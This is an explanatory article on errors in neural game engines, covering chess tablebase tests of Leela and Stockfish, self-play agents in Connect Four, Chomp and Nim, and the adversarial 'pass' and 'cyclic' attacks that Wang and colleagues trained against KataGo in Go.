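With 1,600 visits, twice what Leela used per move in its training games, the engine made one mistake in about 232,000 positions.

Haque sorted the positions by their distance from checkmate. For a drawn position, she used the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. Without search, the strong network made the most mistakes at distances that few positions share, even when the distance was short. In queen against rook, only about 3.5% of all positions are draws. The network played a losing move in 2.0% of the drawn test positions but gave up the win in only 0.15% of the won ones. These results are consistent with a network learning least about positions that are rare in its training, but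 the evidence is indirect, because Haque counted positions in the tablebase and not in Leela's training games. With 400 visits, the network made mistakes only in positions far from checkmate, and rarity no longer predicted them.

Haque then tested Leela on a random sample of 830,716 test positions from one five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. Leela made mistakes in 1.86% of them without search, 0.086% with 400 visits and 0.028% with 1,600. The last figure is about 65 times the four-piece rate. If the sample is representative, Leela gets about 23,000 positions wrong in the full ending even at 1,600 visits. Haque chose this ending partly for its long wins, so the results don't show how a fifth piece affects the error rate in general. Even in the ending's longest win, however, with checkmate 131 plies away, the policy head picked a winning move and the value head rated that move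 highest.

### Wrong moves and wrong values

Haque and colleagues counted wrong moves and left a systematic test of the value head for future work. An engine can evaluate a drawn position as won and still play moves that keep the draw. It can also lose half a point by putting two nearly equal evaluations in the wrong order, even if both are close to correct. The positions Haque and colleagues examined individually include a confident error and an unconfident one.

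In the first, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5. Moving it to c3 only draws, because Black replies 1...Rb6, and after 2 c8=Q Rc6+ White must either lose the queen or take the rook, which leaves Black in stalemate.

Leela scores a position from −1 to +1 as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so a certain draw scores 0. The strong network gave 0.91 to the drawn position after Kc3, which implies a winning chance of at least 91%. It gave lower scores to the won positions after Kd3 (0.85) and Kd5 (0.39). The search preferred Kc3 until about 12,000 visits.

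The other position is a pawn race. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, because both pawns become queens and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. Kb3 only draws. The network evaluated the position at 0.11 after the winning move and 0.15 after the drawing one. Both values indicate a probable draw, so the engine chose wrongly without being confident. The winning check comes on the fifteenth ply, and the position after it has a value above 0.99. The search began to reach such positions at about 2,200 visits, and from 2,700 visits the engine played the right move.

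Errors by the policy head did less harm. In a queen ending, it slightly preferred a drawing check to a winning one, but the value head gave 0.35 after the winning check and 0.01 after the drawing one, and the search switched to the winning check after a few visits. According to Haque, the average value in a branch comes to outweigh the exploration bonus as visits accumulate, so the value head decides the outcome of a long search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same point about AlphaZero-style agents in general, reporting that replacing the value head with a random function makes play almost random, while replacing the policy head with equal probabilities degrades it only somewhat.

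If the value head errs throughout a branch, search can choose a worse move than the policy head alone. In one five-piece position, the policy head chose a winning move, and the search chose the same move for the first 36 visits. From then until about 80,000 visits, the search chose moves that only draw.

Sandmann and colleagues compared the policy and value heads of a recent Leela network on chess puzzles. In puzzles where the policy head missed the solution, the value head missed it too, giving the side to move an average 21.6% chance of winning, against 63.0% in puzzles the policy head solved. Yet in 97.0% of the missed puzzles, the value head preferred the position after the solution move. Like the search in the pawn race, it detects the win once the win is closer.

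Counting an engine's wrong moves misses some of its wrong evaluations entirely. In a chess fortress, the attacker can shuffle pieces for ever without changing the drawn result. Haque and colleagues' test excludes positions where every legal move draws. If some careless move loses, the test includes the position but counts every other move as correct. An engine could evaluate a fortress as seven pawns in its own favour and still get a perfect mark.

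### Stockfish against the tablebases

Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on 17 endings of three to five pieces, taking a 1% sample of the five-piece ones. Without search, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, while Leela spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish was better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece endings, and Leela was better in most of the four-piece ones. They also tested four sets of positions from three of the endings, letting each engine search 400 positions before moving. Both engines made far fewer mistakes than without search, and the gap between them narrowed.

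Stockfish's network made some strange mistakes with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, where it spoiled 2,388 wins out of about 932,000. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions the network misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. The network went wrong about five times as often when it could take Black's last pawn as when it couldn't.

Sadmine and colleagues also tried to measure how many centipawns each engine's wrong moves lost according to that engine's own evaluation. The standard deviations were four to five times the averages, so the averages are weak evidence about either engine's judgement.

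The error rates depend heavily on the settings. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed. Such options are meant to weaken an engine, so this one may have caused some of Stockfish's mistakes. Leela also did much worse than in the earlier study. Without search, it chose wrong moves in 0.96% of queen against queen positions, compared with 0.15% for Haque's strong network. The test sets differ slightly, but a weaker network is a more likely reason for the sixfold gap.

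Neither study covers Stockfish 18 or recent Leela networks, which use a newer design, the transformer.

### Superhuman play and perfect play

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, call play superhuman if its results exceed human level or strong practical baselines, and perfect if a solver confirms that it picks an optimal move in every legal position. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on two small games, Connect Four and Chomp, and checked them against solvers. They report no games against people, so these agents may not be superhuman. Training was also short, at 14,000 self-play games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each version of Chomp.

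The first player in Connect Four can force a win by starting in the middle column. In one of the published games, the agent started elsewhere and gave its opponent a winning position. Over 60 self-play games, 78.5% of the agent's moves matched the solver's choice. Every game had at least one mismatch, and the first came at about the second move on average. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the agent matched the solver only 58.9% of the time. The solver chooses faster wins over slower ones, so a slower win counts as a mismatch here, whereas Haque and colleagues would have accepted it. The Connect Four mismatch rates therefore overstate how often the agent gave up a win or a draw.

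In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the published games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the agent followed this strategy without a mistake.

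Adding one column to a square Chomp board removes its symmetry. In Chomp, missing a winning move always turns a won position into a lost one. The agent found a winning move in 60.9% of the positions that had one on 9 × 10 boards, and in 47.4% on 10 × 11 boards. Its opening move was wrong in all 60 games on each board size.

Kong and colleagues also counted how often self-play produces a misleading training label. In their Connect Four games, the solver found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. In 117 of them (14.4%), the opponent failed to exploit the advantage and that player won, so the position's training label was a win.

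Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the policy head for agreeing with the solver. In Chomp on the 10 × 11 board, the new agent played all 60 games without a mistake. On positions reached by random moves, it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions. They suggest that the agent became brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. In Connect Four, the share of moves matching the solver's rose only from 78.5% to 84.9%, and no game was perfect.

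### Nim and the difficulty of parity

Nim is an even simpler game than Chomp, and its exact solution fits in a few lines. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the pile sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move loses if every count is even, and wins otherwise. Take piles of 3, 5 and 7:

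| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last count is odd, so the player to move wins. Taking one counter from the pile of 7 leaves 3, 5 and 6, where every count is 2. Any move by the opponent then makes at least one count odd, and the player can make them all even again.

The Nim positions 3-5-7 and 3-5-6 differ by one counter, but the first is a win for the player to move and the second is a loss. If one pile is hidden, the remaining piles are compatible with either result. A network normally learns step by step from features weakly correlated with winning, and parity offers hardly any. The labels from self-play are also noisy, because mistakes decide the games early in training.

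Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim and found that adjusting the training settings did little to improve it. The policy head failed to identify the relevant moves, and the value head's long-term evaluations were unreliable. They argue that parity alone doesn't explain the problem, because the difficulties compound during self-play. In *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, a Queen Mary University of London article on the paper's publication in *Machine Learning*, Riis says that self-play can produce a competitive player that still misses the best move in many positions. Such a player is not superhuman at Nim, because a person who knows the rule plays perfectly.

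Riis later proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. If all the counts were even before the opponent moved, the change in a single pile is enough to work out the reply. In *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn this repair rule. When Kong and colleagues tried the same idea on Chomp with the last three positions, the share of correct moves fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9 × 10 board and stayed about the same on the 10 × 11 board. They explain that a move in Chomp removes a whole block of squares, so recent positions do not show a simple local change.

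### Pairs of positions that differ in one fact

Most of these results are counts of wrong moves. To check whether a value network correctly identifies who is winning, a test has to compare its output with the exact value. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* does this for Connect Four by computing the value head's loss against the exact results, but an average loss can hide large errors on rare positions.

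Yu (2026) used a more targeted test in *PokaiTrainer*. PokaiTrainer plays the official two-against-two format of competitive Pokémon, in which both players choose their moves at the same time and chance affects the outcome. Like Leela, it combines a policy head, a value head and search, and trains by self-play. It isn't superhuman. On a public server, it won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people with an average rating of about 1320. Its own rating settled between 1350 and 1400, and it briefly entered the top 500.

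Yu generated 129 pairs of positions in which changing one fact, such as which side is faster or whether a Pokémon is burned, turns a win into a loss. He solved each position several times, treating the unknown later positions as losses, draws and wins in turn, and accepted a result only if it was the same every time. The network's values run from −1 to +1, so an exact evaluator would score the two positions in a pair about 2.0 apart.

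Through most of the project, successive versions of the network gave the two positions in a pair evaluations that differed by 0.05 to 0.14 on average. In rounds 17 to 20 of the final training run, the average gap was 0.16 to 0.23. Yu counted a pair as passed if the gap was at least 0.7, and the networks from these rounds passed at most three of the 123 pairs for which he could score the gap.

The network tended to overrate lost positions. In rounds 11 to 15, its average value for the certified losses was between +0.71 and +0.75. Because no value can exceed +1, an average of +0.75 means that the network rated at least three quarters of those positions as favourable. By round 32, the average had fallen to +0.10. To check whether the search's estimates were causing the optimism, Yu also retrained a late version's value head on game results alone. The new head still gave the certified losses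 an average of +0.22, and Yu concludes that self-play does not cover such positions well enough.

With search, the same networks chose the right move in 11 to 14 of 14 hand-made positions, so they would have scored well on a test of moves alone.

### From solved positions to full boards

The tablebase error rates are low partly because checkmate or a decisive capture is close enough for the search to reach, which can correct a bad evaluation. Most of the remaining mistakes disappeared when the search increased from 400 to 1,600 visits. In the 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela, the locked position had no checkmate or decisive capture for the search to reach.

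The rates also give equal weight to every legal arrangement of the pieces, including many that would hardly ever occur in a game. An engine's error rate in the endings it reaches could therefore be higher or lower. That error rate may not matter much in practice, because engines can consult tablebases while they play.

Most chess fortresses have more than seven pieces, so complete endgame tablebases don't cover them. The failures of the Connect Four, Chomp and Nim agents show that self-play can leave an agent with wrong answers to problems that a short program can solve exactly. These agents learned from far fewer games than KataGo or Leela, so large engines may not fail in the same way.

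Go has no tablebase for the full board, so someone has to capture a large group of stones to prove that an engine was wrong to consider it safe.

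## Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network only to win games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The network eventually learned to do this by capturing large, ring-shaped groups of stones, a strategy the researchers had not set out to produce.

The trained program is called the adversary and the fixed engine the victim. During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. It also has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-source engine has at least this much access.

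An adversary that beat KataGo by being better at Go would reveal little about KataGo's blind spots. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for one that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary human players, even though KataGo beats strong human players.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by a method they call victim-play, in which it played every game against the victim, a KataGo network with frozen weights, rather than against itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was to move, because training on the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

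The adversary's network starts from random weights and is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. A random network loses almost every game to a strong engine, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as the ownership of each point, so the network could learn something from lost games too.

The adversary's search differs from KataGo's in how it predicts the opponent. In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, an engine uses its own policy head for both players, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. In the adversary's version, which Wang and colleagues call Adversarial MCTS, the search picks moves in the usual way at the adversary's turns. At the victim's turns it draws a move at random from the probabilities that the victim's own policy head gives. The average value of a move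 $c$ is then

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over the positions that the search has reached after $c$, and $\hat V(x)$ is the adversary's estimate for $x$, or the actual result if the game has ended. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 if the victim is to move.

This is an almost exact model of a victim that plays straight from its policy head. A victim that searches will sometimes find a better reply than the model predicts. The adversary could predict such a victim more accurately by running the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that would take about 2.5 million victim visits per move, so Wang and colleagues trained with the policy-head model.

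Finally, the adversary trains on a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, and the adversary plays them in order of strength. In the longer of the two main training runs, it began against a very early network that played without search. It moved to the next network whenever it won more than half its games, and after ten such steps it faced the strongest network that had a reliable rating. From then on the network stayed the same, and the victim's search increased from 2 visits per move to 131,072, doubling at most steps. At this stage the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

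### The pass attack

The shorter run, against victims without search, produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network. The run took 20.4 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary claims one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board, with some weak adversary stones scattered through it. KataGo then passes, and the adversary passes too, ending the game and winning on points. The game uses Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go, which score the board as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if that player's stones alone border it, so the adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's much larger area from counting. The team concedes in *Pass attack*, on the project's website, that KataGo could easily have captured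 most of those stones first.

Wang and colleagues recorded the evaluations in 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After its final move in every game, its value head gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning, which means a log loss of more than 5.3 nats for each defeat. It also predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when a pass by the adversary would end the game with KataGo losing by an average of 86 points.

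The adversary's value head estimated a 98.6% chance of winning, and the adversary won 98.8% of its games. Its forecasts had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. If these are errors in the final score, as their size suggests, the adversary typically missed by less than two points and KataGo by more than 220. A six-block network could therefore forecast these endings accurately after training on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because such games are so unlike its self-play. The adversary's forecasts are similarly limited, since they describe games against one victim that tends to pass too soon.

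The obvious objection is that the adversary wins on a technicality. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. Under that custom, KataGo would win these games easily, and a person in its place might well pass too.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost, and that they had set it to use those rules. The network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo's developer estimates that close variants of these rules made up a few percent of the training data, rising to perhaps 10 or 20%. Wang and colleagues had also switched off KataGo's optional features for passing in a more human way. Their reply is enough to show that KataGo's forecast of a 99.5% chance of winning was wrong, since the forecast was for a game under the rules in force.

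KataGo no longer fell for the attack when it used 32 visits or more per move, so the failure is not a serious one. Some earlier networks were so prone to passing that an untrained program could exploit them. One network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. With four visits per move, it was much harder to beat.

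To rule out these wins, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched engine was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits per move. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched engine. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched engine, starting from a random network.

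### The cyclic attack

For some time this second run looked like a failure. In the comments under the team's summary, *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers recalls that they considered cancelling it and let it continue only because they had idle processors. A few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, sampled games from each stage of the training to see how the strategy developed. Early on, the adversary won by various captures with no clear plan. After about 220 million training steps, it got KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by many small fights and stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect two parts of it, and lose the whole group. Most of these groups were not rings, and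 the method had almost no success against a victim with 4,096 visits. Rings became the main pattern from about 270 million steps. Toward 500 million, the adversary had learned to set traps that required looking further ahead, and it began to beat victims that searched.

Midway through this process, a very early KataGo network held out better than the strong ones. It often made unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of these happened to save the big group.

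The table gives the results of the finished adversary, which searched 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | none | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| KataGo, unpatched | none | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| KataGo, unpatched | 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 |

The last row, a win rate of 97.3%, is the most important because the cyclic adversary had trained only against patched victims and might have been exploiting the patch. Another adversary, which the team had started from an early KataGo network, did exploit it. It learned to set up a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The patched engine had to move because it could not pass, but the unpatched engine passed and won. The cyclic adversary beats the unpatched engine as reliably as the patched one, and it still won most of its games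 when KataGo searched ten million visits per move.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, about 14% of the 15,881 or more that KataGo's own training took. A version from about halfway through, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. This is a lot of compute for finding one weakness. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but each game was compute-intensive because the victims searched so much.

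The adversary beats KataGo without playing Go well. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played the public for a month on the Go server KGS, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves.

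### A cyclic game

Pelrine annotated one typical win in *Game analysis*. The victim plays black with 1,600 search visits per move, and an earlier version of the adversary plays white.

- **Opening.** White's first moves are poor by any normal standard. KataGo already gives Black a better than 90% chance of winning by move 9, and a strong human player in Black's place would also expect to win.
- **Inner group.** At move 20 White starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Its shape is one that players would normally write off as dead. White's other stones mostly go near the edges, and Black takes control of the centre.
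- **Ring.** Black's stones close around the small group until they link up with themselves and form a ring.
- **Encirclement.** From move 74 White uses the supposedly dead stones to help surround the ring. This takes more than a hundred moves, and Black answers few of them directly. Pelrine suspects that KataGo ignores them because it is already so strong in that area.
- **Capture.** Black's last chance to save the ring is move 189. Black plays elsewhere, and from then on the ring is lost. The game lasts 109 more moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

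White attacks the ring from both sides. A human playing Black would count the ring's liberties and use a move to save it, usually by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to a safe group. According to Pelrine, the saving moves would be trivial for anyone at KataGo's usual level, and someone who had played for a few months might find them. Black would still have won by a huge margin after defending.

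The adversary's wins tend to be by large margins. *Cyclic attack* shows ten games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up so much of the board to build the trap that it has little left if the trap fails. Rings also need space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 × 12.

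Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game.

### Win probabilities during the games

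In the games that the adversary wins, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. This estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues compared these forecasts with KataGo's forecasts in self-play. At 4,096 visits, they calculated the log loss of its win probability against the final result at each stage of the game. In games the adversary won, the log loss stayed above the self-play average for most of the game and fell close to it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. Many of these games continue well past the capture of the ring, so the drop probably reflects that capture.

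KataGo's evaluation may have been correct for much of that time. In the annotated game, Black was winning under perfect play until move 189, so an estimate near 100% at move 150 matched the true value. It was probably also a fair forecast of self-play, since a copy of KataGo playing White would have been unlikely to attack the ring. But it was wrong as a forecast of the actual game, because KataGo was not going to defend.

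Strictly speaking, the confident misevaluation begins when the ring can no longer escape capture. In 25 randomly chosen wins against a victim with 1,600 visits, Pelrine found that the ring was captured, on average, 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to save it. KataGo was therefore usually near certain of winning for several moves after its position was lost.

The period can be much longer. In one of Pelrine's own games, he judged that the ring could not avoid capture after move 189, although it still had several liberties. The engine resigned only after he captured the ring at move 237.

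KataGo's figure does not always fall just once. In another game from *Game analysis*, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, it went back and forth:

| Move | KataGo's chance of winning, by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group on move 273. The swings came during a ko fight. A ko is a position where the players could keep recapturing a single stone from each other forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing. Whether a large group survives can depend on who wins the ko.

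Under perfect play the result of a position never changes, so each swing means that a player had just made a decisive mistake or that one of the two evaluations was wrong. Both are plausible, and the readings alone can't show which happened. A commenter on the team's summary observed that the adversary often blunders after reaching a won position and then wins it back, because it has learned that its victim won't take advantage. Either way, a player who saw 91% at move 248 had almost no warning of what came next.

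The adversary's forecasts in these games changed much more slowly and were less confident. It had trained on hundreds of thousands of games that ended with a capture or a failed attempt, while KataGo had seen very few positions of this kind. Moving or recolouring one or two stones so that the ring no longer closes dramatically changes many KataGo networks' evaluations, even when the state of the game stays almost the same.

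### Other engines and human players

The adversary had only played KataGo. Wang and colleagues next tested it, without further training, against two other Go engines that can play at a superhuman level. In *Transfer*, they report that it won 3.5% of games (5 of 142) against ELF OpenGo, which searched 80,000 positions per move, and 6.1% (8 of 132) against Leela Zero, which searched up to 40,000 visits. (Leela Zero is a separate program from Leela Chess Zero.) The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it modeled the wrong opponent throughout.

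The rates are low but hard to explain without a shared weakness. Wang points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among roughly the top 250 players, yet the adversary loses to novices. In two of its wins against Leela Zero, the adversary ended up with every point on the 19 × 19 board, winning by 354.5 points as Black and 367.5 as White, the largest possible margins with a komi of 6.5.

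David Wu, KataGo's author, ran ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo on test positions with rings. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post about the attack, he reports that all three made the same massive errors as KataGo. The low win rates are therefore more likely to reflect the adversary's narrow training. An engine that is far ahead rates many moves about equally, and different engines choose differently among them. The adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's choices, so another engine could disrupt its plan by accident.

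Human players were better at transferring the method. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He describes the method as building a small group inside the engine's area, letting the engine surround it, surrounding the engine's stones in turn, and making sure of the capture before the engine defends. He also had to secure enough points elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

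*Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest engine available on KGS at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but the engine had enough points left to win. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

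He also gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, meaning it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A top professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 38. By move 141 he had surrounded the ring, but with so many gaps that the engine could easily have lived inside or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned after losing the group at move 227. Other players have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt with cyclic attacks.

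Pelrine's wins show that the adversary does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones that a neural network happens to react badly to. A person can describe the plan in a few sentences, and a strong player can carry it out against several engines. According to the 2023 post, most readers could not do it.

Timbers and colleagues (2022), whose work Wang and colleagues describe, had already used much the same method to train an opponent against a different engine, a reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaZero. They also let the opponent's search use the victim's network and raised the victim's search budget in stages. Their opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 visits. AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it by three chains of comparison, with results ranging from somewhere in the world's top 300 to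 slightly above the best humans.

It is less clear what Timbers and colleagues' opponent exploited. An earlier version of their paper described a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passing at the end of the game, which sounds like the pass attack. Their result is good evidence that an AlphaZero-style engine other than KataGo has weaknesses that training can find, but not that AlphaZero misjudges rings.

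### Whether such an engine is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it is odd to call the best engines better than all humans if a strong amateur can beat them nearly every time, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap.

One commenter replied that the credit belongs to a computer, because people carried out the strategy but a program found it, using a sizeable fraction of the compute that went into training KataGo. The post's author compared this with ordinary preparation. A chess player who uses a computer to find the refutation of Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening, and then wins with it, has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter was unconvinced, since the adversary could play against a copy of KataGo any number of times. He thought that if a player could put millions of questions to a simulated Carlsen, it would be borderline whether the human had beaten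 him.

The analogy works better for Pelrine's games than for the adversary's. A memorised refutation is useful against one player in one opening, whereas Pelrine learned an idea about large groups and applied it to engines the adversary had never trained against.

It is unclear whether people would have found the idea unaided. One commenter on the team's summary guessed that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas would have found it within ten weeks. But KataGo had been public since 2019 and Leela Zero for longer, and many enthusiasts would have been glad to beat them. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the weakness before.

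Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. By the usual standard of match results and ratings, KataGo at 4,096 visits was superhuman, and Pelrine's wins don't change that. If it means that no human can reliably beat the engine, KataGo and Leela Zero were not superhuman in 2023 at the search settings Pelrine faced. KataGo has since trained on rings, which stopped this adversary until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further.

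Ratings also place players on a single scale of strength, on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat a weak one. Wang and colleagues rely on this assumption when they estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at about 128 visits per move. The assumption fails for their adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to a novice, so no single rating can describe both results.

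### How often rings arise without an adversary

The 97.3% is how often KataGo loses to one opponent that trained for a million games to beat it, though it is sometimes quoted as an error rate. Game theorists would treat the figure as a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against it than perfect play on both sides would allow. Perfect players who played each colour equally often would split their games evenly, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, and a better adversary could only raise that bound. This kind of experiment cannot measure how often KataGo's evaluations are wrong in games against other opponents.

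Victim-play shows that the bad positions can arise in actual games, since KataGo chose all its own moves, built the rings itself and did not defend them. Many composed chess fortresses, by contrast, can be criticized as positions that no sensible game would produce. KataGo's network was fixed, though, so it made the same kind of mistake in game after game, whereas a human player would adapt after losing one large group.

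The only figure for ordinary play is Wu's estimate that large rings not already safe for some other reason arise in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up every few years and usually makes the Go news. KataGo had played about 56.6 million self-play games by the version that Wang and colleagues attacked, so at Wu's upper limit about 57,000 of them would have had such a ring. He thinks the true share was much lower but has not published a count.

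## What more search does to a wrong evaluation

KataGo lost to the adversary while searching thousands of positions before every move. Unlimited search would make an engine play perfectly, but how well a feasible search corrects a wrong evaluation depends heavily on the position. KataGo corrects some of its mistakes within 5,000 visits but still makes others after a billion.

### Nine wrong leaves and one right one

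Search corrects a bad evaluation by reaching positions that the value head rates correctly. For example, KataGo's value head rates the position correctly once the opponent has captured a ring of stones, but the correction reaches the root slowly.

Suppose that KataGo is to move and its ring is already doomed, so the position is lost whatever it plays. The search has reached ten positions, the leaves of its tree. In nine of them the ring is still on the board, and the value head gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning. In the tenth the opponent has captured the ring, and the value head gives 1%. The searched evaluation is

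$$\frac{9 \times 0.99 + 0.01}{10} = 0.892.$$

All ten positions are lost, yet the one correct leaf has lowered the average only from 99% to 89%. The line to the capture is now the opponent's best, so later visits tend to follow it, and each adds another leaf at 1%. Eight more such visits bring the average down to 50%, and about 80 more bring it below 10%.

The search also chooses KataGo's own moves, and when a line starts to look bad, it switches to another defence if there is one. The leaves after that defence start at 99% again, so the search must find the capture there too. The root evaluation falls sharply only after the search has refuted every plausible defence. Moves that delay the capture also keep the evaluation high, because they push the capture beyond the positions the search has reached. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

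More search never begins to correct the evaluation if the policy head directs every visit away from the tenth leaf, or if the value head misjudges every leaf, as in a chess fortress.

The more moves there are before the capture, the more visits the search needs to correct the evaluation. While every leaf is evaluated at 99%, no move looks better than another, and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If the capture takes six particular moves in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, about one visit in a million reaches it. If it takes eight, about one in 100 million does. Real lines need fewer visits, because many replies are obvious and the policy head gives them most of the probability.

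### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's only loss in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol was the fourth game, on 13 March. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, reports in his match blog, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee, who had White, then found move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

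Google's account of the match puts the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. This is probably the probability AlphaGo's policy network gave the move, since that network had first learned to predict human moves. With the constants Wu gives for KataGo, a search would need about 3.3 million visits to a position before it tried a move that unlikely. AlphaGo used a different formula, so this is only a rough guide to how little its search would have looked at move 78 before it was played.

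The low probability can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee's move, but not what followed, because from move 79 onward the search started from a board with Lee's stone already on it. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis on Twitter saying that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore chose four moves, from 79 to 85, before the output fell. Either the value network misjudged the positions that the search reached, or the search missed the ones that mattered. The two values Hassabis reported aren't enough to tell which.

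A 70% estimate is too uncertain to count as a confident error, and it may have been right when AlphaGo made it, since Hassabis puts the mistake at move 79. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a commercial analysis site, claims that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation, but it gives no search settings. If that is correct, Lee's move did not refute AlphaGo's position, and AlphaGo's reply decided the game.

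DeepMind already knew of such weaknesses. In an interview summarised by Hsu (2020), David Silver, who led the project, described "holes" in AlphaGo's play that showed up in roughly one game in five, and he had predicted that it might lose one game of the match that way. DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to remove these holes. KataGo still had the hole that the cyclic attack exploits.

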